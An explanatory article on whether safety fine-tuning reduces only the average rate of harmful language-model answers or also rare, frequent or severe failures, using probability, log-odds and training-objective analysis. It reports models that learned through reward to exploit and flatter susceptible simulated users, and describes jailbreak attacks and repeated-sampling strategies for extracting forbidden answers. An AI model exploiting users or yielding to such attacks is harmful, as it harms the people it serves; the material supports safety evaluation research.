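# Does safety fine-tuning lower only the average rate of undesired behaviour, or also its tail?

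## Prompts, repeated samples and failure probabilities

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a user's question, it produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gains most of its abilities in pretraining, when a developer trains it to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents. Those documents contain much that the developer doesn't want the model to reproduce for anyone who asks, so the developer trains it further. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this further training meant to make harmful or otherwise undesired answers less likely.

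Developers usually report the effect of safety fine-tuning as an average, such as harmful answers to 8% of test prompts before and 1% after. The remaining failures might be spread thinly across all the prompts or come from a handful that fail nearly every time, and they might be trivial or grave. Because the model's answers vary, a prompt that drew a safe answer in the test may draw a harmful one on the hundredth try. It is hard even to ask whether fine-tuning improves these things along with the average without a precise definition of a prompt's probability of failure.

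### How developers fine-tune for safety

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training after pretraining into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Developers can add safety examples at any of these stages.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers to a set of prompts, by making each token of an answer more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training minimises the sum of −log π(y_t | x, y_<t), where x is the prompt, y_t is the t-th token of the example answer, and π is the probability the model assigns to it. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), developers train for safety by mixing ordinary instructions and answers with toxic prompts whose example answer is a refusal. A model can also write the example answers. In *From Hard Refusals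 to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI add the relevant safety policy to prompts, record a reasoning model's answers, discard the unsafe ones, and train on the rest with the policy removed from the prompts.

In preference fine-tuning, each training example holds one prompt and two answers, one marked as better. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then adjusts the language model towards answers with high predicted reward. Direct preference optimization, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as fine-tuning directly on the pairs, skips the reward model. Lambert points out that, unlike imitation, preference fine-tuning compares whole answers and also gives the model examples of what to avoid, which matters for safety.

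In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. Yuan and colleagues multiply a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, something in between for a borderline case, and 0 for a severe or definite violation, which makes the total score 0 however helpful the answer is.

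Fine-tuning recipes vary a lot in how much of their data concerns safety. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data of its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources. Of the 200,000 prompts in the preference data for the "Think" version, 11,881 (about 6%) come from three safety collections. The better answer in each pair came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the worse one from a model with 0.6 billion, so the two answers differ in general quality but not necessarily in harmfulness. The reinforcement learning prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction-following and general chat, with no safety category. "Safety fine-tuning" can therefore refer to quite different procedures, and a finding about one may not apply to another.

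### Why one prompt draws different answers

At each step, a language model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model converts the logits into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. Usually, the probability of token i is proportional to exp(z_i / T), where z_i is its logit and T is a setting called the temperature.

Suppose only two first words are possible, "Sorry" with a logit of 6 and "Sure" with a logit of 2. At temperature 1, "Sure" has a probability of about 1.8%. This drops to about 0.03% at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 12% at temperature 2. An answer that opens with "Sure" is much more likely to go on and comply, so a single draw near the start can determine whether the model complies. A real answer involves hundreds of draws, each from tens of thousands of possible tokens, so the effect of temperature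 on the final answer is less simple.

Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, repeating a prompt often gives different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes this variation in commercial services, and Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, names floating-point arithmetic on graphics processors as a likely cause. Users also cannot always choose the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a user specifies, so a test of that model with "fixed sampling settings" uses the temperature set by the provider.

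### From verdicts to probabilities

The judge that decides which answers are failures may be a person, a program that searches for refusal phrases, or (most often now) another language model that checks each answer against a written rule.

The studies use different rules for counting failures. Larsen's judge sorts answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, count an answer as harmful if their judge scores it 0.75 or higher on a five-level scale from 0 to 1. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, counts every answer that the judge does not label safe and coherent, including gibberish. The same answers could therefore yield three different failure counts, even if no judge made a mistake.

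For a fixed model, prompt, sampling setup and judge, the prompt's failure probability p is the chance that one sampled answer is a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the elicitation probability, and Angell and colleagues call it query-risk. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) calls it the latent failure probability, "latent" because nobody can observe it directly. Each answer gives only a yes or a no, like one toss of a coin with unknown bias.

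The coin model assumes that repeated answers are independent. Broadwater treats this as an approximation, since the same temporary conditions on the provider's side may affect several answers from a service. Error margins that rely on independence may then be too narrow.

Each prompt in a set has its own failure probability p, so the set has a distribution of failure probabilities. The average of these probabilities, E[p], is the mean failure rate. Both the distribution and its mean depend on which prompts are in the set. For example, a mean failure rate of 2% on a benchmark of requests for malware and poisons is little help in estimating the rate on everyday requests about recipes and spreadsheets.

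To get from p to repeated attempts, start with a single prompt. The chance that all of N independent answers are safe is (1−p)^N. Averaging this over the prompts gives the expected share that survives N attempts, and the rest have failed at least once:

Failure within N attempts = 1 − E[(1−p)^N]

Papers on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, call this quantity ASR@N, for attack success rate at N attempts. However, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) let each attempt draw a new wording of the harmful request as well as a new answer. Their success probability is therefore defined for a request and a method of attack, whereas the failure probability above is defined for one prompt with fixed wording.

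The formula depends on the whole distribution of p, and the mean alone does not determine the result. Take three imaginary sets of prompts, each with a mean failure rate of 2%:

| Failure probabilities in the set | Within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has p = 0.02 | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% of prompts have p = 0.2, the rest never fail | 2% | 9% | 10% |
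| 2% of prompts always fail, the rest never do | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A test with one answer per prompt would find a failure rate of about 2% in every row. After 100 attempts per prompt, about 87% of the prompts in the top row have failed at least once, because 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87. The bottom row stays at about 2% because its failing prompts all failed on the first attempt. These two rows are the extremes. For any set of prompts with mean failure rate μ, the expected share that fail at least once within N attempts lies between μ and 1 − (1−μ)^N. It reaches the upper limit when all prompts have the same failure probability, and the lower limit when every prompt either always fails or never does.

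This makes failure within N attempts an awkward measure of safety on its own. The sets in the top and bottom rows produce the same number of harmful answers per thousand, but the top row looks forty times worse in the last column.

"Never" is an idealisation, because the temperature formula gives every token some positive probability. The probability p is zero only if the software cuts off improbable tokens before drawing, as some settings do. It matters how small p is and how many prompts have a p close to zero. For one prompt, the chance that none of N attempts produces the behaviour shrinks exponentially with N. Averaged over many prompts, it can shrink far more slowly, as a power of N, if enough of them have a tiny p. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives the power laws of repeated sampling from this variation in p across prompts.

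### Three things called "the tail"

In statistics, the tail of a distribution contains its rare, extreme values. Writers on model safety use the word for at least three different things, so a claim about whether fine-tuning affects "the tail" is unclear until the reader knows which meaning applies.

In one usage, the "tail" means the prompts with unusually high failure probability, p. If most prompts have p below 0.001 and a few have p above 0.5, those few are the upper tail. Jones and colleagues describe this tail with quantiles. The value of p that only one prompt in n exceeds indicates the highest p to expect among n prompts. They also measure the share of prompts with p above a threshold chosen to pick out prompts that fail routinely.

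A model can also fail rarely on a prompt that looks safe, perhaps once in a thousand answers. The extreme event is then a particular answer to a prompt the model otherwise handles well. Five sampled answers to such a prompt will all be safe 99.5% of the time. Angell and colleagues distinguish the distribution of inputs from the distribution of outputs, and they argue that safety tests have mostly examined the inputs. A developer could fix the model's behaviour on every prompt that fails half the time and leave these rare failures unchanged.

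"Tail" can also refer to how bad an answer is. Two models might each fail on one answer in a hundred, the first with a vague outline of a crime and the second with working instructions. Yes-or-no verdicts would give both models the same failure probability, but a severity score would distinguish them because it grades each output. One can then compare the models by their highest score among k answers to the same prompt, the worst-of-k. The safety score of Yuan and colleagues is a graded rating of this sort. Applying a cut-off such as 0.75 turns a graded rating back into a yes-or-no verdict and loses the difference between bad and very bad.

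### Rare failures at large volumes

Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, as Jones and colleagues point out, while widely used models handle billions of queries a day. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. That makes one harmful answer a day on average, and the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%. Their shortcut of multiplying the two numbers would give 100%, because it works only while the product is well below one. At a billion queries a day, the same rate means about a thousand harmful answers. That might be tolerable if the answers were only a nuisance, but even one could be too many if it gave instructions that help someone cause mass harm.

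It is less obvious that the shape of the distribution matters here. If n queries are drawn independently from the same traffic and each gets one answer, the chance that none fails is (1−μ)^n, where μ is the mean failure rate for that traffic. This chance depends on the distribution only through its mean. Under the same assumptions, a developer needs only the mean to estimate how many harmful answers to expect next week.

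But a user who wants a forbidden answer can have a script send the same prompt a thousand times. If the prompt's failure probability is 0.001, the user has about a 63% chance of getting at least one such answer. That chance depends on the failure probability of the one prompt, not on the average over everyone else's prompts.

An ordinary test may also be too small to measure the mean failure rate. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 has a failure probability of 0.5 and the rest never fail. The mean failure rate is then five in a million, or 5,000 failures in a billion queries. A test set of 1,000 prompts from the same traffic would contain no failure-prone prompt about 99% of the time, and the developer would then measure a failure rate of zero.

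## Mean shift, variance compression and tail clipping defined

A claim about what safety fine-tuning did to the tail needs a baseline for how much the failure rate on the worst prompts would have fallen if fine-tuning had helped equally on every prompt. But "equally" has no obvious meaning for probabilities. If a model fails on one prompt 50% of the time and on another 1% of the time, fine-tuning can't lower both rates by ten percentage points, because the second is already only 1%.

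### Equal changes in log-odds

If the probability of failure is p, the odds of failure are p/(1−p). A probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1, and 0.01 gives odds of about 0.0101. The logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, can be any real number, so it can always be lowered further. Subtracting a constant from the log-odds divides the odds by a constant factor.

Suppose fine-tuning divides every prompt's odds of failure by 50, which lowers every prompt's log-odds by about 3.9:

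| Failure probability before | Failure probability after | Fall in percentage points | Log-odds before | Log-odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.952 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0196 | 48 | 0 | −3.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 1.0 | −4.6 | −8.5 |

Fine-tuning leaves the log-odds gap between the prompts that began at 0.5 and 0.01 unchanged at 4.6, so the worse prompt still has 99 times the odds of failure of the better one. In percentage points, the gap between them shrinks from 49 to about 2, which makes the prompts look more alike. Measuring in percentage points also makes fine-tuning appear to have changed the middle prompt a lot and the other two very little.

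Log-odds are also linked to how a model picks its words. In the earlier example with two possible first words, the log-odds of "Sure" are the difference between its logit and that of "Sorry", divided by the temperature. If fine-tuning raised the logit of "Sorry" by the same amount on every prompt, the log-odds of "Sure" would fall by the same amount on every prompt. Real answers involve many more draws, so this supports using log-odds as a baseline, but it is not a theory of what training does. When p is small, the odds nearly equal p, so an equal fall in log-odds means that every failure probability fell by nearly the same factor.

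On the log-odds scale, failure probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion are 6.9 apart, about the same distance as between 0.01 and 0.9. Developers would care far more about the second difference. A change in the overall spread of log-odds can come entirely from prompts that almost never fail, so the top of the distribution needs to be measured separately.

### The three changes on one set of prompts

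A **mean shift** lowers every prompt's log-odds of failure by about the same amount. **Variance compression** reduces the spread of log-odds between prompts, apart from any mean shift. **Tail clipping** reduces the highest failure probabilities, or the most severe outputs, by more than a mean shift would.

Here are four imaginary prompts before fine-tuning and after three versions of it. Every version includes the same division of the odds by 50.

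| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompt D | Mean failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 15.3% |
| Mean shift only | 2.0% | 0.22% | 0.020% | 0.002% | 0.55% |
| Mean shift, and half the spread in log-odds | 0.36% | 0.12% | 0.036% | 0.011% | 0.13% |
| Mean shift, and nothing left above 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.020% | 0.002% | 0.06% |

Compression brings the highest and lowest failure rates closer together. Compared with the mean shift alone, it makes prompt A much safer but makes prompt D fail almost six times as often. Clipping changes only A and B.

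Compression and clipping often occur together, since lowering the top usually narrows the spread, but either can happen alone. If the safest prompts improve less than the rest, the spread narrows while the top ends up where a mean shift would put it. If both the worst and the safest prompts improve more than the rest, fine-tuning can clip the tail without narrowing the spread.

Clipping is defined relative to a prediction, which an analyst can get wrong. Failure-prone prompts dominate the mean failure rate. After the plain mean shift, prompt A alone accounts for 89% of it. If the analyst chooses the uniform shift that reproduces the mean failure rate of the clipped results in the bottom row, the predicted failure probability for prompt A is 0.2%, only twice the actual figure, so there seems to be little clipping. A shift estimated from prompts C and D gives a prediction of 2%, twenty times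 the actual figure. The second method is better because the improvement in the tail doesn't affect the prediction.

A lower mean failure rate doesn't prove a mean shift either, because variance compression alone can lower it. Halving the spread of the four prompts' original log-odds while keeping their average the same reduces the mean failure rate from 15.3% to 5.8%.

### Floor effects

Most safety tests produce a list of yes-or-no verdicts. If a share m of the verdicts are failures, the variance of the whole list is m(1−m), which depends only on the failure rate. When that rate falls from 8% to 1%, the variance falls from about 0.074 to 0.010, regardless of whether the differences between prompts grew or shrank. Any fall from a rate below one half lowers the variance in the same way. The smaller variance is therefore not additional evidence that the model behaves more consistently.

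The variance of the list has two parts:

m(1−m) = Var(p) + E[p(1−p)]

Var(p) measures how much the failure probability differs between prompts, and E[p(1−p)] measures the randomness in sampling an answer to each prompt. With one answer per prompt, we can estimate only their sum, which is 0.0196 for all three sets of prompts in the earlier table because each has a mean failure rate of 2%. Var(p) is 0 when every prompt has p = 0.02, 0.0036 when a tenth of the prompts have p = 0.2, and 0.0196 when 2% of the prompts always fail.

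Even if every p were known exactly, the raw scale would cause trouble. Var(p) can never exceed m(1−m), so a mean close to zero forces the variance close to zero too. Similarly, Meehl, Karl and colleagues (2000) point out in *An Introduction to Trends in Extreme Weather and Climate Events* that a change in mean rainfall also changes its variance, because rainfall doesn't follow a normal distribution.

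### Why spread matters more further out

The climate literature also has a result on how the mean and the spread each affect extremes, and it applies to any continuous score, such as a severity rating or a prompt's log-odds.

Suppose the log-odds of failure across a million prompts follow a normal distribution with mean −6 and standard deviation 2. A typical prompt fails about once in 400 answers. About 1,350 prompts fail at least half the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0 or more, at least 3 standard deviations above the mean. If fine-tuning lowers every prompt's log-odds by 1, or half a standard deviation, about 230 prompts still fail that often, a roughly sixfold cut. If fine-tuning instead leaves the mean alone and shrinks the standard deviation by 20%, about 90 prompts still do, a fifteenfold cut.

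The comparison comes out differently at other thresholds:

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the original mean | Cut from lowering the mean by half a standard deviation | Cut from shrinking the spread by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 2 | 3.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 3 | 5.8-fold | 15-fold |
| 4 | 9.3-fold | 110-fold |

Katz and Brown pointed out in a 1992 paper on climate extremes that the more extreme an event is, the more a change in variability matters relative to a change in the mean. For a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding a threshold t is 1 − Φ(z), where z = (t−μ)/σ is the threshold's distance from the mean μ in standard deviations σ, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small change in the mean alters this chance at the rate φ(z)/σ, where φ is the height of the normal curve. For a small change in the standard deviation, the rate is zφ(z)/σ,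 which is z times as large. Equal changes therefore have equal effects one standard deviation above the mean, and beyond that a change in the standard deviation has the larger effect. Meehl and colleagues also state this condition when they report the result.

The tail's sensitivity to each kind of change does not show which kind took place, and climate researchers have reached different answers for different extremes. *On the importance of changes in weather variability for changes in extremes* (2013), a review on a climate blog, cites work by Schär and colleagues that found Europe's 2003 heat wave extremely unlikely if only the mean had changed. It also cites two studies in which the change in mean temperature best explained the frequency and duration of heat waves. The review adds that temperatures may not follow a normal distribution, which could also explain the 2003 heat wave. Prompts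 may not follow one either. If a few of them exploit a specific gap in a model's training, they may form a cluster far from the others that a normal curve fitted to ordinary prompts would not predict.

### The same mean with more or less spread

Less spread seems to improve the tail, but it also has a drawback when the mean failure rate stays fixed.

The Beta distribution is a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α+β). For a given mean, a larger α+β means less spread. Feng and colleagues use it to describe how success probabilities vary between harmful requests. For example, two fine-tuned models could both have a mean failure rate of 2%, with failure probabilities that follow Beta(0.08, 3.92) in the "uneven" model and Beta(2, 98) in the "even" model.

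| | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | 2% | 2% |
| Prompts with p above 0.2 | 2.8% | fewer than one in 100 million |
| Prompts with p below 0.001 | 66% | 0.5% |
| Failure within 10 attempts | 10% | 18% |
| Failure within 100 attempts | 24% | 75% |
| Failure within 1,000 attempts | 36% | 99% |

The last three rows come from an exact formula that Feng and colleagues prove. For a Beta distribution, the expected share of prompts with no failure in N attempts is

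E[(1−p)^N] = Γ(α+β) Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α+β+N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For the even model and 100 attempts, this reduces to (99 × 98)/(199 × 198), or about 0.246, so 75% of prompts fail at least once.

The even model has no prompts that fail very often, but almost all of its prompts will fail eventually. In the uneven model, 28 prompts in every thousand fail more than a fifth of the time, and two thirds fail less than once in a thousand answers. The reversal happens because raising the failure rate of a bad prompt barely changes its chance of failing at least once within N attempts. A prompt with p = 0.2 is almost certain to fail within 100 attempts, so raising p to 0.4 makes no practical difference. Spreading the same increase over prompts that hardly ever fail makes many more of them fail at least once.

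Going from the uneven model to the even one counts as both variance compression and tail clipping. The standard deviation of the log-odds falls from about 12.6 to 0.8, and the highest failure probabilities disappear. But the average log-odds rise from about −14 to −4, because the model fails more often on many prompts where it almost never failed before. Whether this is an improvement depends on the threat. People who share prompts known to work would find plenty for the uneven model but none as reliable for the even one. An attacker who repeats one specific request would do far better against the even model. Ordinary users, who send each prompt once, are equally safe with either model.

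Feng and colleagues measured a reversal like this when they ran two attacks against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on 159 harmful requests. One attack uses a trained model to write suffixes for the request, and the other randomly alters letters and capitalisation. The suffix attack succeeded more often on a single attempt, but random alteration had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, random alteration had succeeded on about 93% of the requests and the suffix attack on about 75%. The study compared two attacks rather than one model before and after fine-tuning, but it shows that a ranking based on single attempts can reverse when attempts are repeated.

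### Refusals and severity

Severity gives the average and the tail another way to come apart. A model can lower its average severity by complying with harmful requests less often, or by giving milder answers when it does comply. If refusals score zero, then

Mean severity = chance of compliance × mean severity given compliance

Benchmarks for agents (language models that use software tools to carry out tasks) often report these quantities separately. *AgentHarm* (2024) reports an average harm score, a refusal rate, and a harm score for only the runs in which its checks detect no refusal.

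The distinction matters because the mean can fall while the worst outputs stay just as severe. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 20% of the time. On a severity scale from 0 to 1, its compliant answers average 0.5, and one in ten reaches the maximum. If refusals score 0, the mean severity of all answers is 0.1. After fine-tuning, the model complies only 2% of the time, with the same mix of severities. The mean falls to 0.01, but one in ten compliant answers still reaches the maximum.

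The worst-of-k would still tend to fall, because fewer of the k answers comply. The chance of a maximum-severity answer on one attempt drops from 2% to 0.2%, so the chance of at least one in 100 answers drops from 87% to 18%. An attacker would need ten times as many attempts, 1,000, to have about the same chance as before (86%). Tail clipping in severity would be a fall below the 18% expected from extra refusals alone. A more direct test is to compare the worst answers in equal-sized samples of compliant answers from before and after fine-tuning.

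Such a comparison can mislead if the compliant answers come from different requests. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes the harm score without refusals as a measure of safety "conditional on acting", so it covers only the cases where the model acts. Suppose a model gives 150 mild answers with a severity of 0.2 and 50 serious ones with a severity of 0.8, for an average of 0.35. If fine-tuning turns all the mild answers into refusals and leaves the serious ones unchanged, the average among compliant answers rises to 0.8, although no answer got worse. If it turns only the serious answers into refusals, the average falls to 0.2, although none of the remaining answers became milder. Comparing severity request by request avoids most of this problem.

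Refusals have the same effect on scores for harmless tasks. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) tests several defences on the benign tasks in AgentHarm, where a refused task scores zero. The defences lowered the average score, but the scores with refusals excluded suggest that much of the drop came from agents refusing tasks rather than doing them badly.

Some evidence suggests that training can also change the severity of compliant answers. Yuan and colleagues trained models with penalties proportional to the severity of unsafe answers, and report that the remaining failures were less severe than those of models trained to refuse. Part of their evidence compares OpenAI's GPT-5 with the earlier o3, but those models differ in much more than safety training, so the paper's controlled experiments are better evidence of the training's effect.

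### Inconsistency across repeated answers

The spread in variance compression is a spread between prompts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "variance" for something else, the inconsistency of a model's repeated answers to one question. They want to know whether a model that errs tends to make the same error every time, as one would expect if it pursued a wrong goal, or a different error each time. They split the error on each question into two parts:

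Error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always errs in the same way and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

The squared-error version of this split can be applied to yes-or-no failures by scoring a safe answer as 0 and a failure as 1. A prompt that fails with probability p then has a squared bias of p² and a variance of p(1−p), which add up to p. Its error-incoherence is the variance's share of that total, or 1−p. A prompt that fails 1% of the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 99%, whatever causes the failures.

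This makes the measure a poor guide to the three changes defined above. Dividing the odds of failure by 50 for the two prompts with failure probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 is a pure mean shift, but it raises their combined error-incoherence from 51% to 98%. Variance compression at a fixed mean failure rate also raises error-incoherence, because reducing the variance between prompts increases the variance within them. The uneven model has an error-incoherence of 78%, compared with 97% for the even model.

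Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 or earlier, on multiple-choice questions, software repair, and questions about attitudes relevant to AI safety, such as self-preservation. They did not compare models before and after safety fine-tuning. They generally collected at least 30 answers per question. Their most consistent finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. When they divided the answers to each question at the median reasoning length, the longer half was more incoherent but about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected from statistical theory.

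The paper suggests from this that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM, in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, objects that a model with very little variance and even less bias would count as highly incoherent despite hardly ever being wrong. He adds that error-incoherence fell as the Gemma 3 models got larger in four of the five groups of questions. In the comments, one of the paper's authors agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The authors then revised their blog post to clarify that the measure is separate from the overall error rate.

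The finding that error-incoherence rises with reasoning length holds up better, at least as a correlation. Models make more errors on questions that take them longer, but for yes-or-no errors a higher error rate would by itself lower error-incoherence, so the arithmetic above doesn't explain the rise. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests the rise may occur because a long chain of reasoning can justify more of the available answers than a short one. If so, the rise would come from the questions rather than the models.

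## What fine-tuning objectives do to frequent and rare failures

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to maximise or minimise a formula called the objective. For the most common objective in preference fine-tuning, we can work out the ideal result exactly, and it is a pure mean shift. Real training falls short of this ideal in several ways, most of which affect frequent and rare failures differently.

### Reward with a penalty for change

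A model trained only to earn reward may lose other abilities, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the standard objective as

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, and β sets the price of change. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers from the new model. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise.

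To find the best possible π, define a candidate

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives, for each prompt,

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the new model, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero. The optimum is therefore π*, which is the old model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

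Now suppose the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a failure. Relative to failures, every safe answer becomes exp(1/β) times more probable, so

p_new/(1 − p_new) = exp(−1/β) × p_old/(1 − p_old)

The log-odds of failure fall by 1/β on every prompt, whether the model used to fail on it half the time or once in a million answers. A β of about 0.26 produces the division by 50 in the earlier tables, and halving β would square that factor to 2,500. No positive β reduces a nonzero failure probability to zero.

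This yes-or-no reward also leaves the mix of failures unchanged. If one failure in ten was grave before training, one in ten will be grave afterwards. A graded reward reduces severe failures more than mild ones. For example, if the reward falls in proportion to severity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is 0.25, training to the optimum cuts the probability of answers of severity 0.25 by a factor of 2.7 relative to safe answers, and that of answers of severity 1 by a factor of 55. In theory, then, the graded penalties of Yuan and colleagues should shrink the severity tail.

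Direct preference optimization has the same ideal optimum but doesn't train a separate reward model. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, which *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) sets out. In that model, the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The formula for π* implies a reward of β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x), and the Z(x) term cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so a developer can fit π directly to the preferences. The result matches π* if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the pairs cover every kind of answer the model might give, and training finds the best fit. Real preference data, such as the Olmo 3 pairs described earlier, rarely come close to meeting the second condition.

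### Errors in the reward and gaps in the prompts

The log-odds of failure fall by the same amount on every prompt only if the reward gap between safe answers and failures is the same on every prompt. If the gap on prompt x is Δ(x), the log-odds fall by Δ(x)/β, and differences in the gap add to the spread of log-odds across prompts.

In the earlier example of a million prompts, whose log-odds of failure have a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 2, about 29,000 prompts fail at least 10% of the time. Lowering every prompt's log-odds by 3.9 leaves about 60 such prompts. If the reduction averages 3.9 but varies independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, about 290 remain. More would remain if the reward model made its largest errors on the most failure-prone prompts, which seems plausible for requests that disguise their purpose. Where the reward model cannot detect a failure,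 the gap is zero and the odds don't change.

Fine-tuning makes a harmful answer more likely if the reward favours it. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) deliberately produced this effect in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* by training 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with rewards from simulated users, half of whom approved of short-sighted or flattering answers. Many of the models learned to exploit those users specifically. Larger models did this less when the prompt gave them the role of a therapist (the rank correlation with size was −0.84), but more when they gave general advice (+0.81) or discussed politics (+0.72). An average over all users would understate the harm to the susceptible half.

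The objective also averages only over the training prompts and does not directly constrain the model's answers to other prompts. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training makes existing refusals more probable without removing the ability to produce harmful content, and that the effect is unlikely to extend to unfamiliar attacks. Its argument draws on studies of reinforcement learning for reasoning, so it applies to safety partly by analogy. The formula for π* is consistent with the claim that the ability remains, since it only reweights answers the starting model could already give.

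### Training that stops early

The optimum is where training would end if it ran until no further gain was possible. Developers stop sooner, and a simple model illustrates how stopping early can change the result.

Suppose each prompt has a single adjustable number, its log-odds of failure ℓ, and prompts share no parameters. There is no KL penalty, and training follows the exact slope of the expected reward, which is 1 − p. Since a small change in ℓ changes p by p(1−p) times as much,

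dℓ/dt = −p(1−p)

where t is the amount of training in arbitrary units. Solving the equation shows that the quantity 2ℓ + exp(ℓ) − exp(−ℓ) falls by exactly t, which gives these results:

| Failure probability at the start | After 100 units | After 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.89% | 90% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 0.50% | 0.091% |
| 0.1% | 0.091% | 0.050% |

After 100 units, the prompt that began at 50% fails only about twice as often as the one that began at 1%, and their gap in log-odds has shrunk from 4.6 to 0.8. Training has reduced the variance between prompts rather than lowering all their log-odds equally. When a prompt's failure rate p is small, 1/p rises by about one per unit of training. After t units, prompts that started well above 1/t are therefore near 1/t, while those that started well below it have hardly changed, so nearly every prompt still fails at a low rate.

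The top row is an exception to the compression. When almost every answer fails, small changes in log-odds barely affect the reward, so the prompt's failure rate stays high for a long time. Supervised fine-tuning on refusals avoids this problem because its loss in this simple model is −log(1−p), which makes the log-odds ℓ fall at the rate p. With this loss, 100 units of training would take the 99.9% prompt down to 1.1%. When p is small, supervised fine-tuning slows just as much as reinforcement learning.

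In a real network, prompts share parameters, so learning to refuse one request for a poison recipe probably makes the model more likely to refuse others, including some it already refused almost every time. The illustration isolates one effect of stopping early and isn't a forecast for any actual model.

### Failures that training never samples

The illustration also assumed that training uses the exact slope. In on-policy training, the model learns from answers it has just generated, and the developer has to estimate the slope from a few of them. Eshuijs and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and updates the model using the differences between their rewards.

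If a model fails on a prompt 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight answers contain no failure (0.99^8 ≈ 0.92). With a yes-or-no reward, all eight answers in such a group get the same score, so there are no differences to learn from. A developer would need about 13 groups on average to get one with a failure, and about 125 if the failure rate were 0.1%. The same problem occurs when the model fails 99% of the time, because about 92% of groups then contain only failures.

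Over enough repetitions, the rare informative groups would make up for the empty ones, but training may use each prompt only a few times. Eshuijs and colleagues trained each model on 600 prompts with five answers to each. In groups of five, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers is absent from 95% of groups.

In their therapist setting, where the reward favoured exploitation, two models of about 7 billion parameters without safety training became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models. Safety-trained chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. They attribute this to safety training having made harmful answers too rare for GRPO to sample and reinforce. By the same logic, a penalty cannot suppress a failure that never appears in the samples, although the experiments did not test this.

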